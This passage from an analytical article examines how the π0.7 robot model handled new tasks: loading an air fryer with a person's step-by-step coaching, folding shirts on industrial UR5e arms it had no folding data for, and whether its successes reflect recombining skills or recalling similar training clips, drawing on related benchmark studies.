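These tests show limited recombination. π0.7 had probably already learned all the necessary movements, including grasping objects, opening doors and placing things in containers, so the tests don't show that it could work out an unfamiliar one. The complex descriptions gave a familiar movement a new target, the bussing task paired familiar objects with the wrong containers, and the fridge task put familiar steps in a new order. The bussing task is the clearest example because the company knew which pairings its recordings of the task contained.

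Even this limited kind is difficult for other models. In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes in which the robot could do up to 16 tasks, so that a model could not learn to rely on the picture alone. They fine-tuned nine models on 3,750 recordings, then tested them with new combinations of words from the training instructions. For instance, a robot trained to push a red block and pick up a blue one might then have to push the blue one.

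In scenes that tested properties such as color and size, π0.5 attempted the right thing 100% of the time with familiar instructions but only 32.4% of the time with new combinations. In scenes that tested the path an object should take, the share of tasks it completed fell from 81.3% to zero. The model did make some use of language, because its average score across all the tests dropped from 55.7% to 12.3% when the researchers left the instruction blank.

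The usual remedy is to give each scene several instructions, but this may not be enough. Guo and colleagues' training scenes each had many instructions, and the models still failed on new combinations. The remedy did improve instruction following in experiments by Glossop and colleagues, who used a vision-language model to write alternative instructions for existing recordings. π0.7's training data has something similar, since annotators describe each step of an episode separately.

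The researchers did not test π0.7, and they note that it had more varied data and a richer prompt than the models they fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on a few thousand recordings may also have weakened abilities those models already had. Still, their method has an advantage over Physical Intelligence's tests because they know exactly which combinations appear in the fine-tuning data. In a dataset as large as π0.7's, a recording of a person putting a plate in a fridge could easily go unnoticed.

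## How did it manage to load an air fryer?

A person talked it through the job at first, though nobody steered its arms at any stage. When Physical Intelligence just told π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the robot did only part of the job. It did much better when someone gave it spoken instructions one step at a time. The company then trained another network on those instructions. With that network giving the instructions, the robot worked alone about as well as it had with the person's help.

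The reversed fridge and bussing tasks were variations on jobs the company had recorded. The company had collected no demonstrations of loading an air fryer, so the robot had to put together the whole task.

### A single command

Physical Intelligence used one of its mobile two-armed robots and began with the plain instruction "load a sweet potato into the air fryer". The company says the robot made a "reasonable attempt", completing part of the task after a few false starts. The paper says more bluntly that simply asking for a long, unfamiliar task like this one "would not work". Both can be true, because a robot can open the air fryer, pick up the potato and still fail. The company released a video of the attempt but no score for it, so the size of the later improvement is unknown.

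Physical Intelligence blames the complexity of such tasks, which have several stages and can take up to five minutes. π0.7 plans only one second of movement at a time. A five-minute task takes 600 to 1,000 plans, which must all work toward the same goal. On a familiar task, the network has learned from recordings what usually comes next, but it had no recording of what to do with a sweet potato once the air fryer was open.

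The model's short visual memory probably made this harder. A closed air fryer looks much the same before the robot has opened it as after the potato has gone in. With images from only the last five seconds, the network could easily misidentify the stage of the task.

### Coaching the robot

The coach fills in the subtask field of the prompt and updates it as the robot works, while the task field still names the whole job. The table below includes the paper's five example instructions. The times, the robot's responses and the slip are invented to show how a session might go.

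| Time | Instruction from the coach | What the robot does | Points so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | Grasp the handle of the air fryer with the left hand | Closes the left gripper on the handle | 0 |
| 0:15 | Open the air fryer with the left hand | Pulls, but the gripper slips off | 0 |
| 0:25 | Grasp the handle (repeated) | Takes a firmer grip | 0 |
| 0:35 | Open the air fryer (repeated) | Slides the basket out | 1 |
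| 0:50 | Pick up the sweet potato with the right hand | Lifts the potato off the counter | 2 |
| 1:10 | Put the sweet potato into the air fryer | Drops it into the basket | 3 |
| 1:25 | Close the air fryer | Pushes the basket back in | 4 |

The task is scored out of four points, one each for opening the air fryer, picking up the sweet potato, placing it inside and closing the air fryer. The paper describes the task as using an air fryer "to cook a sweet potato", but the robot gets no points for setting a temperature or a timer, so it can score 100% without turning the air fryer on.

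The coach contributes quite a lot in this example. The coach knows the order of the steps, chooses which hand the robot uses and where it grips, and decides when a step is complete. The coach can also spot a failure and repeat an instruction. Suppose each of the four scored steps works 80% of the time. A robot that gets one try at each step will complete the sequence only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the coach notices every failure and the robot can try each step a second time, the chance of success rises to 96% for each step and 85% for the sequence.

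π0.7 still has to find the handle in the camera images, choose a way to grasp it and produce the movement. Physical Intelligence says this is "harder than it seems", because the model must understand detailed instructions and connect them to the right objects.

A good plan from a person was not enough to get the potato into the air fryer. Physical Intelligence also tested π0.5 and π0.6 with coaching on this task and two similar kitchen tasks, and both did very poorly. Like π0.7, they had no training data showing the movements for these tasks. The company concludes that the older models generally couldn't follow language well enough to benefit from coaching.

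The comparison depends partly on how the coaches behaved. The paper doesn't report how often they could repeat an instruction or whether they knew which model they were coaching. A coach who expects a model to fail may give up on it sooner. The gap between the models was large, though, and this is unlikely to explain all of it.

The first two stages used the same π0.7 network with different prompts. This suggests that the model could already produce the necessary movements when it received the plain command, but lacked a way to choose the next step and notice when one had gone wrong. Those movements may not have been entirely new to the model, because its training data included a few recordings involving air fryers.

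Coached runs went even better when π0.7 also received generated subgoal images. The instruction "open the air fryer" doesn't specify whether to pull out a basket, lift a lid or swing down a door, but a picture of the basket sticking out toward the robot shows which way to pull.

### New tasks from one instruction

π0.7 didn't need a coach for every new task. Physical Intelligence also tested it on short tasks for which it had collected no specific robot data, giving the robot only a plain instruction.

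| Task | What the robot had to do | Published scoring list |
|---|---|---|
| French press | Push the plunger through the coffee to the bottom | 1 point |
| Rice | Pick up a scooper, scoop rice and pour it into a cooker | 3 points |
| Wiping | Wipe objects such as a ruler and a pair of headphones with a cloth | None |
| Spinning | Spin objects such as a desk fan and a gear set | None |

The company reports strong performance on these tasks. The standard for success is clear for the French press but less so for the headphones. Without a scoring list, it's hard to know whether the robot had to clean both ear cups or just pass the cloth over part of the headband.

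These tasks help explain why coaching works. "Open the air fryer" is about as short a task as "press the plunger", and both require a fairly simple movement on an object the robot rarely or never handled in training. Coaching splits one long unfamiliar task into short ones, which π0.7 can often do from a single instruction each.

Scooping rice has three scored steps and loading the air fryer has four, yet only the rice task worked from a plain instruction, so the number of steps can't be the only difference between the two groups. The rice task may have worked because the rice cooker was already open, and the robot only had to move food from one open container to another. With the air fryer, it also had to operate the appliance before and after handling the food.

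Subgoal images made little difference to the short tasks. For some of them, a still picture adds little because the result is hard to see. A desk fan looks almost the same after its blades have turned, and a wiped ruler may look just like an unwiped one. That doesn't explain the French press, since a picture can easily show the plunger at the bottom. The instruction for that task may already have contained everything the model needed.

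### Fries and a bagel

In the second of the coaching test's three appliance tasks, the robot had to pull out an air fryer basket and dump eight fake fries onto a plate. The task was worth only two points, one for getting all the fries out of the air fryer and one for getting them all onto the plate. The robot lost half its score if a single fry landed on the table, and it could lose both points if one stayed stuck in the basket.

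The third task, toasting half a bagel in a toaster oven, was the longest. The robot earned one point for each of seven steps:

- opening the oven
- putting the bagel in
- closing the oven
- turning the knob to start it
- taking a plate from an overhead cabinet
- taking out the toasted bagel
- putting it on the plate.

Unlike the sweet potato task, this one includes a point for switching on the appliance. But a robot that does everything correctly except turn the knob still scores 86%, even though the bagel is never toasted.

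Coached π0.7 did much better than coached π0.5 and π0.6 on all three tasks. The company reports these results as task progress, so they are not directly comparable with the success rates it gives for the short tasks.

### Training a replacement for the coach

A robot saves little work if someone has to talk it through a task every time. In the final stage, Physical Intelligence used the coaching sessions to train a high-level policy to give the instructions in place of a person.

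Physical Intelligence had already divided the work this way in an earlier system called Hi Robot, which used π0 for quick, practiced movements and a vision-language model to work through complex tasks. The company compared the vision-language model to the "little voice" a person hears when cooking an unfamiliar dish but not a routine one. In the air fryer experiment, a person first provided this guidance, and a network then learned to imitate it.

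Each coaching session produces a series of training examples. An example contains what the robot observed, the overall task, the instructions so far and the instruction that the coach gave next. The company fine-tunes a copy of π0.7 to predict the last of these from the others. In the notation used for π0.7 itself, the objective amounts to

maximize E[ log p(next instruction | observations, task, earlier instructions) ]

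This is the ordinary training objective of a language model, with camera images added to the text. The examples teach the network which instruction comes next and, if they include moments in the middle of a step, when to give it. If the coach's instruction was still "open the air fryer" while the basket was halfway out, for example, the network can learn not to move on too early. The list of earlier instructions distinguishes a closed air fryer that has not been opened yet from one that already contains the potato.

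Coaching takes very little input from the person. In a two-minute teleoperated demonstration at 50 steps per second, the operator supplies 6,000 steps of movement. Each step has 14 numbers for the two arms, so that is 84,000 numbers. In a coached run of the same length, the person might give five to ten short sentences, and π0.7 produces all the movements.

### The robot on its own

The company made five tasks autonomous in this way: the three appliance tasks, scooping rice, and moving a plate of food from the microwave to the fridge. In all five, the robot made about as much progress with the high-level policy as it had with live coaching. In the company's video of the air fryer task, π0.7 also receives generated subgoal images.

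This method probably can't do much better than the coached runs, because the high-level policy learns which instructions to give and when, but doesn't improve the robot's movements. If π0.7 can't grip the knob on a toaster oven, a well-timed "turn the knob" won't help. To improve further, the company would probably have to train π0.7 itself on the task, which it suggests doing through reinforcement learning or more detailed coaching.

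Physical Intelligence describes the autonomous tasks as "fully unseen". This is accurate for π0.7, which had no demonstrations of them, but the high-level policy was trained on examples of the task it was tested on. The coached runs are therefore better evidence of zero-shot ability. The autonomous runs show that a robot can learn a task from spoken instructions, which could be more useful in practice.

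How useful coaching is depends on how much of it the robot needs, and the company says only that it coached the robot "multiple times". Ten five-minute sessions would take less than an hour. Two hundred would take almost 17 hours, which is within the 1 to 20 hours of new data the company had needed to adapt π0 to a task. Even then, the person coaching wouldn't have to know how to teleoperate a robot.

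The task and the kitchen were both new to π0.7 when the coaching began, but the company doesn't report whether a high-level policy trained on one air fryer can handle a different one in another kitchen. A policy that works only with the original appliance would need new lessons for each home. The paper also doesn't make clear whether a single high-level policy handled all five tasks. If each task needed its own, the company would again be training specialists, though it would need only sentences from a person to train them.

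The experiment did not test π0.7 with instructions chosen by a language model that had no coaching data, even though any good language model can list the steps for loading an air fryer. If the robot had done nearly as well with the language model's instructions, most of the benefit would have come from dividing the task into steps. If it had failed, the coaching sessions must have taught the high-level policy something else, such as how to recognize when a step is finished or which instructions π0.7 follows reliably.

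Physical Intelligence envisions future models that might "think through" an unfamiliar task, try a plan and revise it after seeing the outcome. As The Decoder points out, π0.7 doesn't do this on its own. For a long new task, a person has to work out the steps first.

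## How did it fold shirts on a robot that had no folding data?

π0.7 had learned the two halves of the job separately. Its training data showed small, lightweight arms folding shirts, and it showed a pair of large industrial arms, the two-armed UR5e system, doing other things. In the test, the model had to fold shirts with the industrial arms. With the help of generated subgoal images, it succeeded in 80% of attempts. Experienced operators steering the same arms, who had never folded a shirt with them before, did about as well.

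### The robot was already in the training data

The UR5e pair was rare in the training data but not absent from it. Two of the other transfer tests used tasks that Physical Intelligence had recorded only on that robot. Readers could conclude otherwise from the company's web announcement and tweet, which both describe "a new robot" folding laundry. ForkLog's news report, *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills*, changed this to "a new type of robot".

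| | Small two-armed robot (BiPi) | Two-armed UR5e |
|---|---|---|
| Folding shirts and towels | In the training data | Only in the test |
| Putting a bag in a backpack, nesting food containers | Only in the test | In the training data |

The pairing of task and robot was new. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (Ai, Christensen and Su, 2026) argues that researchers should distinguish this kind of test from transfer to a robot with no training data at all. Its first author, Bo Ai, also worked on π0.7. Recordings of a robot doing other tasks show what its cameras see and how its arms respond to commands. The model would not have this information for a completely new robot. The amount of UR5e data therefore matters, but the π0.7 paper gives no figure.

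### Why a small robot's movements don't work on a large one

In these tests, π0.7 outputs target angles for the joints, and the same angles put a longer arm's gripper in a different place. Take a simplified arm that moves in a flat plane and has two segments, of lengths L₁ and L₂. Its gripper is at

x = L₁ cos θ₁ + L₂ cos(θ₁ + θ₂)

y = L₁ sin θ₁ + L₂ sin(θ₁ + θ₂)

where θ₁ is the angle of the shoulder and θ₂ the angle of the elbow. Set the shoulder to 0° and the elbow to 90°. If both segments are 30 cm long, the gripper is 30 cm along each axis. If they are 40 cm long, it is 40 cm along each axis, and it misses the sleeve by 14 cm.

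The UR5e arms differ from BiPi's in their weight, their position at the sides of the table, and the shape of their gripper fingers. They also run at 20 steps per second instead of 50. A gripper moving at 10 cm per second covers 2 mm per step on BiPi and 5 mm on the UR5e, so a model that kept BiPi's step size would move the larger UR5e arms at 40% of the intended speed. The speed label in the prompt is also measured in steps, and the paper doesn't specify whether the company adjusted it for this test.

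The prompt has no field for the robot's name, so π0.7 has to identify the robot from the camera images and joint positions. This is probably easy with the UR5e, because its arms look very different from BiPi's.

Physical Intelligence's earlier models transferred no better when they output gripper positions instead, although this might seem to solve the problem of length. Similarly, *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) found that existing models showed little or no transfer to new robots even when they used gripper positions.

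A likely reason is that gripper positions solve the problem only if both robots should move their grippers along the same path. Ai, Christensen and Su point out that a robot with a different body sometimes needs a different way of handling the object, which a shared format for movements cannot supply.

### Four easier transfers

Before the folding results, the paper reports four transfer tests with simpler tasks, in order of how much the robots differed.

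| Task | Robots in the task's training data | Robot in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several mobile, static and single-armed robots | BiPi | π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 all did well |
| Putting a bag in a backpack | Two-armed UR5e | BiPi | π0.5 did very poorly, π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Nesting food containers and stacking their lids | Two-armed UR5e | BiPi | π0.5 did very poorly, π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
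| Putting two shirts in a grocery bag | BiPi | Single-armed UR5e | π0.7 did significantly better than both earlier models |

Setting a table was the easiest case because the recordings showed several types of robot doing it, which helps the model learn what the task requires regardless of the robot. The recordings for the backpack and the containers all came from one robot, which was bigger and heavier than BiPi.

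π0.6's good results on those two tasks are informative. It had neither the episode metadata nor the subgoal images of π0.7, so this much transfer doesn't depend on them. Some of the credit belongs to whatever changed between π0.5 and π0.6, which included a newer backbone. π0.7's own advantage appeared in the grocery bag task, and Physical Intelligence reports that it also held for the most demanding transfers, such as folding.

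The task changes along with the robot, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the robot's body. The grocery bag task has the largest gap between robots, but it is also the only one of the four that involves handling loose cloth. Testing one task on several robots, from most to least similar, would show more clearly how each model's performance changes as the gap grows.

The scores again measure task progress. A robot can earn two of the three points without getting the bag into the backpack, and two of the four points in the grocery bag task are for picking up the shirts.

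The grocery bag task required a different approach. People controlling BiPi hold the bag open with one of its arms and insert the shirt with the other. On the single-armed UR5e, π0.7 picked up a shirt and placed it in the bag, which the taller arm can reach into. The paper describes this as discovering a new strategy. That may be too generous, since the robot had no second arm to hold the bag, and placing objects in containers is one of the most common things robot arms are trained to do. Still, a model that could only copy its recordings of this task could not have done it with one arm.

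### Folding with the industrial arms

The UR5e robot folded both towels and T-shirts. In the laundry tasks the shirt comes out of a basket, but here it starts flat on the table, so the robot doesn't have to spread it out first. The robot makes the first two folds with both arms and the last with its right arm. Each fold earns a point if it is within 5 inches (about 13 cm) of where it should be. This margin is generous, but a success requires all six points, including three for the quality of the finished fold.

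On BiPi, operators often tilt the gripper and press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 lowered the gripper vertically instead, which suits the position of the larger arms.

Ai, Christensen and Su distinguish two kinds of transfer. In motion-level transfer, the robot keeps the same pattern of movement and contact and changes only how its joints produce it. In strategy-level transfer, it reaches the same goal by a different method. For example, one robot might shake a garment open, while a slower one has to unfold it in stages. The vertical grasp falls somewhere between the two, because π0.7 gripped the cloth differently but still made a series of folds much like those in its training data.

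The company says π0.7 discovered this grasp too. A simpler explanation is that the UR5e recordings of other tasks already contained many vertical grasps, because they suit those arms. π0.7 could have learned where to fold a shirt from BiPi, and how to grasp with the UR5e from its recordings of other tasks. In that case, it would have usefully combined these skills without inventing a new grasp. Comparing the grasp angles in the company's UR5e recordings with those in the folding test would help check this explanation.

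Generated subgoal images improved the folding significantly. The world model had no examples of the UR5e folding laundry either, but it starts from the robot's current camera images, so it can generate images of the UR5e's own grippers holding the shirt. Physical Intelligence describes this as a visual analogy between the two robots, in which the images suggest grasps and cloth positions that are reasonable for the larger one. What π0.7 had learned from other UR5e tasks could then help it reach the scene in the image.

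The 80% success rate is for π0.7 with these images, and the paper's text gives no figure for π0.7 alone.

### Does it match experienced operators?

For comparison, Physical Intelligence had ten of its own operators fold shirts by teleoperating the UR5e arms. They were in the top 2% of its operators by experience, averaging 375 hours of teleoperation across all robots. They had experience with BiPi, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e pair. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. The starting position, time limit and scoring were the same as for π0.7, and the company told the operators to aim for success.

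| | Operators | π0.7 with subgoal images |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80.6% | 80% |
| Task progress | 90.9% | 85.6% |
| Number of attempts | 30 | Not stated |
| Average progress in failed attempts (calculated from the figures above) | 53% | 28% |

The company's web page says that π0.7 "actually matches" the operators' success rate, while the paper calls the performance "comparable". The measured rates are almost identical, but there were too few attempts to show that the true rates are also that close. With 24 successes in 30 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is roughly 63% to 90%. If π0.7 also made 30 attempts, its true rate could plausibly be 20 percentage points higher or lower than the operators'. The operators' rate is also less certain than it would be with 30 independent attempts, because three attempts by the same person tend to have similar results.

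The paper doesn't state how many attempts π0.7 made. The two reported percentages fit 30 attempts, with 24 successes and 154 of 180 points, but they fit 15 attempts equally well. With 12 successes in 15 attempts, the interval for the success rate would widen to about 55% to 93%.

The operators' 80.6% success rate doesn't fit the 30 attempts that ten people would make at three each. Twenty-four successes out of 30 would be 80.0%, and 25 would be 83.3%. Both of the operators' percentages do fit 31 attempts, with 25 successes and 169 of 186 points. Perhaps one person made an extra attempt, which would hardly affect the comparison, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

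The failed attempts show a difference that the success rates hide. Every success earns full marks, so the average progress in failed attempts is

(task progress − success rate) / (1 − success rate)

The operators' failed attempts averaged (90.9 − 80.6) / 19.4, or 53%, which is about 3.2 of the six points. π0.7's averaged (85.6 − 80) / 20, or 28%, about 1.7 points. When the operators failed, they had usually done a good part of the job, whereas π0.7 had done less of it. Both averages come from only a handful of failures, so the real difference could be smaller. Still, a slightly crooked shirt is much less of a problem in a laundry than one the robot has barely folded.

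The company calls the operators the "strongest possible baseline", but they were folding on the UR5e pair for the first time and would probably do better after an afternoon of practice. Each person's second and third attempts may already show some improvement, but the paper doesn't give separate results for each round. A model trained on folding demonstrations from the UR5e itself would also be a stronger comparison, because it would show how much performance is lost in the transfer.

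The robot was also hard to teleoperate, which put the operators at a disadvantage. The study therefore shows that π0.7 is about as successful as a skilled person making a first attempt on an awkward machine. That is still impressive for a model with no demonstrations of the task on that robot.

### What other experiments on transfer have found

Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer*, investigated which recordings from other robots are most useful. (Finn is also an author of π0.7.) They fine-tuned π0.5 on a few demonstrations from the target robot and varied the data from other robots. The target robot's demonstrations did not show the exact task or setting of the test.

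In simulation, adding more camera angles and more varied scenes steadily improved the success rate, but adding more kinds of arms and grippers raised it only from 42% to 44%. When the arms and grippers differed, paired recordings beat unpaired ones by about 23 percentage points on average. In paired recordings, two robots do the same task in the same way, and software stretches or compresses the recordings in time so that their movements line up.

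If Physical Intelligence recorded some of the same tasks on BiPi and the UR5e pair, π0.7 could have learned from them how one robot's movements correspond to the other's, which may explain its success at folding shirts. Physical Intelligence recorded table setting on several kinds of robot, but the paper doesn't report how many tasks BiPi and the UR5e pair have in common. The subgoal images could also have helped π0.7 relate the two robots, by showing the UR5e pair at a stage of folding that the model had seen only on BiPi.

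Yang and colleagues call transfer with no data from the target robot "impractically difficult". Zha and colleagues had managed it a month earlier, though only with simple tasks. Their model has much the same design as π0.5, but its backbone learns to predict movements as ordinary phrases, such as "move forward 5 cm", instead of FAST tokens. Such phrases describe the same motion for any arm and resemble the text the backbone was originally trained on.

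The model was tested on three single-armed robots absent from its training data, with two tasks per robot and 20 attempts per task. The tasks included picking up a towel and pouring from a bowl. The model succeeded in more than half of its attempts on average, about twice as often as the best alternative trained on the same data. Publicly released models, including versions of π0.5, never succeeded on these robots. The robots were less familiar to the model than the one in the shirt test, but the tasks were much easier because they needed only one arm and no careful folding.

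*HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, describes a closer parallel to π0.7's test. It used two similar arms, Piper and Piper-X. The model had training data for both, but demonstrations of the five test tasks came only from Piper. On Piper-X, the model averaged 63% task progress, compared with 17% for π0.5. Its results ranged from 38% for putting an object in a bag to almost 92% for putting objects in a basket.

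Lin and colleagues' model receives an explicit description of the robot's joints and how they connect, but π0.5 does not. The two arms have the same cameras and the same number of joints, so π0.5 had little information about which one it was controlling. A model without such a description may therefore adapt less easily to a slightly different arm than to one that looks completely different. This could have helped π0.7 with the UR5e.

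Hiding the robot's body from the model can also help. *Cloak* (Piseno, Tevet and Liu, 2026) covers the gripper in the wrist camera's image, where it takes up much of the view. A model trained this way with one two-fingered gripper also worked with another gripper, another arm and a five-fingered hand without any new data. *UniLatent* (2026) instead uses matching simulated camera images of two robots to align how a network represents them, which lets a policy trained on one arm run on another of similar shape.

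Ranking these methods by their scores would be a mistake. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that results like these are not directly comparable because the studies differ in how much data they have from the target robot and in how they control it. Here the tasks and scoring differ too. π0.7 adds a long, two-armed task with soft cloth, on a robot very different from the one in the demonstrations.

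### Record on cheap arms, work with industrial ones

If this transfer becomes reliable, companies could record demonstrations on cheap, lightweight arms that are easy to steer, then use the skills on industrial arms that carry heavier loads. Suppose a company has 40 tasks and five kinds of robot. Recording every task on every robot would take 200 sets of demonstrations. With good transfer, the company would need 40 sets, plus enough data from each robot on how it moves.

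Transfer could also help a robot produce its own training data. At an 80% success rate, 100 attempts by the UR5e would yield about 80 good folds without anyone steering the arms. People would still have to reset the shirt and judge the results, but the next model could train on that robot's own folds.

Physical Intelligence's customers cannot rely on this yet. Developers using the service the company opened in October 2026 upload data and fine-tune a model before running it on their own robots. The shirt result suggests that they may eventually need fewer demonstrations of each task. It does not suggest that they could skip collecting data from a new robot, because π0.7 already had recordings of the UR5e arms at work, and a customer with custom-built hardware would have no such recordings.

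## Is it recombining skills or recalling similar examples?

Whether π0.7 combined skills or repeated something it had seen depends on what was in its training data. For the shirts, Physical Intelligence could be fairly confident about what the data contained, since it knows which of its robots have folded laundry. For the air fryer, it had to search the data, and it found recordings closer to the task than you would expect from the phrase "no demonstrations".

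### What the search found

Physical Intelligence searched at length for where the robot had learned what an air fryer is. The company found two episodes from a home in which one of its robots handles an air fryer basket, as well as data from DROID, an open-source collection of recordings of Franka robot arms. One home episode is labeled "push the frying basket into the airfryer". The other's label describes putting the basket at the left end of the counter, although the company says the robot closes an air fryer in both episodes.

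Press accounts give a lower count of relevant episodes than the company's page. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* mentions only two in the whole dataset, one of a robot pushing an air fryer closed and one of another robot placing a plastic bottle inside. It leaves out one of the two home episodes on the company's page. That page also lists DROID data without giving the number of episodes, so there are at least three recordings.

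The DROID clip matters most. The Decoder watched it in the company's video and saw the Franka arm open an air fryer drawer and put a bottle inside, which it considers structurally very close to loading a sweet potato. Together, the recordings cover every step that earned π0.7 a point:

| Scored step | Closest match in the recordings |
|---|---|
| Open the air fryer | Franka arm opens an air fryer drawer |
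| Pick up the sweet potato | Franka arm handles a bottle |
| Place it inside | Franka arm puts the bottle in the drawer |
| Close the air fryer | The company's robot pushes a basket in |

Physical Intelligence is also right that these episodes look "quite different" from what its mobile robot did. A Franka is a single arm with seven joints, while the mobile robot has two arms with six joints each, so π0.7 could not have replayed the clip. It had to adapt the task to a different robot, replace the bottle with a potato, and add the closing step from a different recording. That is more than playback, though less impressive than working out how to use an unknown appliance.

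The search may have missed other examples. Looking for air fryers would not turn up a clip that an annotator had labeled "put the bottle in the drawer". According to the company's paper, similar appliances also appear in its videos of people.

On the other hand, a few clips are a tiny part of the data. If π0.7 trained on 20,000 hours of recordings, a one-minute clip would be less than a millionth of the total. The company's older models did very poorly on this task even with coaching. The company doesn't say whether they trained on the same clips, but if they did, the clips alone were not enough.

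Success can also depend on how the instructions are worded. Lucy Shi, a researcher at the company, told reporters that an early air fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that half an hour spent improving the explanation raised this to 95%. New wording can't teach the network a movement, so the network must already have had the ability. It would help to know whether the successful wording resembled the labels on the clips. If it did, the instructions may have worked by making the network recall a task from its training.

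### "Remixing"

Physical Intelligence concedes much of this in its paper. With such varied data, nobody can definitively sort tasks into seen and unseen, because a related skill may appear under another label or within a different task. The model may succeed mainly by "remixing" behaviors from other situations. But the company argues that remixing is the essence of compositional generalization, and that it makes little practical difference whether a behavior is truly new or a new combination of old ones. Either way, a user could ask for a task instead of collecting data for it.

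This is a good answer to the objection that the parts were in the training data, since compositional generalization requires them to be there. The Decoder's objection is different because the DROID clip already shows the appliance being opened and something being put inside, which left less for π0.7 to combine.

The company is also right about usefulness, since a person who wants help in the kitchen doesn't care how the robot knows what to do, as long as it works. The distinction matters when that person buys a pressure cooker with a twist-off lid. A model that recombines skills freely needs to have learned about twisting lids and filling pots from any recordings, while a model that depends on close examples needs a recording of something very like a pressure cooker. Both could load the air fryer, but only the first would be likely to manage the pressure cooker.

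Physical Intelligence cannot yet make such predictions reliably. Shi says it is very hard to tell where the model's knowledge comes from, or where it will succeed or fail. The remixing argument is also hard to refute without a measure of how far a task is from the training data, because its defenders can count every success as a new combination of skills and blame every failure on a missing skill.

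The distinction also affects how much a robot gains from more data. Sergey Levine says that once a model starts remixing, its capabilities grow "more than linearly" with the amount of data. If a robot can handle 50 kinds of object and recombines its skills freely, learning one more motion could give it 50 new pairings of motion and object. If it needs close examples, it gains only the pairings that someone has recorded, and its abilities grow roughly in proportion to the data.

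### Which results can recall explain?

Some of π0.7's results are much harder to explain by recall than the air fryer.

| Result | Closest known training data | Does recall explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Loading the air fryer | The DROID clip and two home episodes | Largely, apart from the change of robot |
| Rotating a gear | None reported | Unclear |
| Moving food from the microwave to the fridge | The same job in the opposite direction | Poorly |
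| Folding shirts on the UR5e arms with a vertical grasp | Folding on BiPi, other tasks on the UR5e | Poorly |

The gear example comes from Ashwin Balakrishna, another researcher at the company, who described buying a gear set at random and asking the robot to rotate a gear, "and it just worked". This surprised Balakrishna, who had usually been able to guess what a model could do from its data. Choosing the object at random keeps a researcher from picking something the robot is likely to know, but an unfamiliar object doesn't always need an unfamiliar movement. Pushing the edge of a gear may be much like pushing a knob or a lid. The company hasn't reported a search for similar recordings. People are also more likely to repeat stories of surprising success than of failure.

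The fridge task suggests that π0.7 recombines skills, because recalling the closest recording would have produced the wrong behavior. But the robot needed generated subgoal images to succeed, so some of the recombining may have happened in the world model rather than in π0.7.

Shirt folding on the UR5e is the best evidence that π0.7 recombines skills, because it is much easier to check that no UR5e has folded laundry than that no air fryer appears in thousands of hours of kitchen recordings. π0.7 also had to combine what it had learned from two robots. The changed grasp adds only a little evidence, because the model could have learned it from the UR5e's other tasks.

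### Tests with known training data

Researchers can separate recombination from recall more cleanly if they control the training data. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni did this for language in 2018 with SCAN, a set of simple commands that a network must translate into sequences of actions. In one version, the training data includes "jump" only on its own, but includes other verbs in combinations such as "walk twice". The test includes "jump twice", which a person who understands "twice" gets right immediately. The networks Lake and Baroni tested nearly always failed, although they did almost perfectly when the test commands were a random sample of the whole set.

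Developers of large language models train on too much text to design it this way, so they look for contamination, meaning test questions that also appear in the training data. They commonly search that data for long runs of words shared with each question. They can also write new questions after training has ended. According to The Decoder, the same debate is now arriving in robotics, but the word search doesn't work as well there because two recordings of the same action never match pixel for pixel, and their labels may have no words in common.

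The closest equivalent to SCAN for robots is a test by Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) in *Same Scene, Different Task*. They tested four publicly released models, fine-tuned on the LIBERO collection of simulated tasks, on new pairings of familiar objects and destinations. For example, the models had learned to put a wine bottle on a rack and a bowl on a stove, and were then asked to put the bottle on the stove.

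| Model | Success on known pairings | Success on new pairings | Did a known task with the same object | Did a known task with the same destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.6% | 2.9% | 9.6% | 48.8% |
| π0-FAST | 88.8% | 19.5% | 41.9% | 4.1% |
| π0.5 | 97.4% | 50.9% | 38.4% | 2.8% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.1% | 2.0% | 39.3% | 25.5% |

The last two columns show how the models failed on the new pairings. The models often completed a familiar task that matched half the instruction. For example, π0.5 picked up the wine bottle and put it on the rack.

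Yang and colleagues then built a stricter test with cubes and plates in four colors. The demonstrations showed only matching pairs, such as a blue cube on a blue plate, which left 12 of the 16 combinations for the test. After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 succeeded in simulation every time on matching pairs and 8.4% of the time on the others. On a real arm, it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with matching pairs and 9 of 60 with the rest.

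The researchers also tried a training method that gives a recorded scene an instruction for a new combination, then uses other recordings of the required skill to teach the network what the instruction means. With the same demonstrations, success on new combinations rose to 84.2% in simulation and to 43 of 60 on the real arm. The demonstrations therefore contained enough information for the model to recombine the skills, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't teach it to do so. This fits Physical Intelligence's view that the training method matters as well as the data.

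Combining skills is also difficult when a robot has to do two things at once. *SkillVLA* (2026) tested this by teaching three skills to each arm of a two-armed robot, then asking for every pairing of a left-arm skill with a right-arm skill. It found that general-purpose VLAs almost never succeeded.

### Recall can look flexible

A robot that recalls a task doesn't necessarily repeat the same movement. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) objected that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only by tiny shifts in the objects' positions. *LIBERO-PRO*, their version, changes the objects' appearance and positions, the wording of the instructions, the task and the surroundings. They reported that models scoring above 90% on LIBERO fell as low as zero. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood.

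*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of those scores were too low because the benchmark's code gave the models the original instruction but scored them on the changed one. With this corrected, π0.5 scored between 11% and 53% on changed tasks, depending on the group of tasks. When objects swapped places, which the fault didn't affect, it scored between 9% and 47%. Both ranges are still far below its scores of 92% to 99% on the unchanged tasks.

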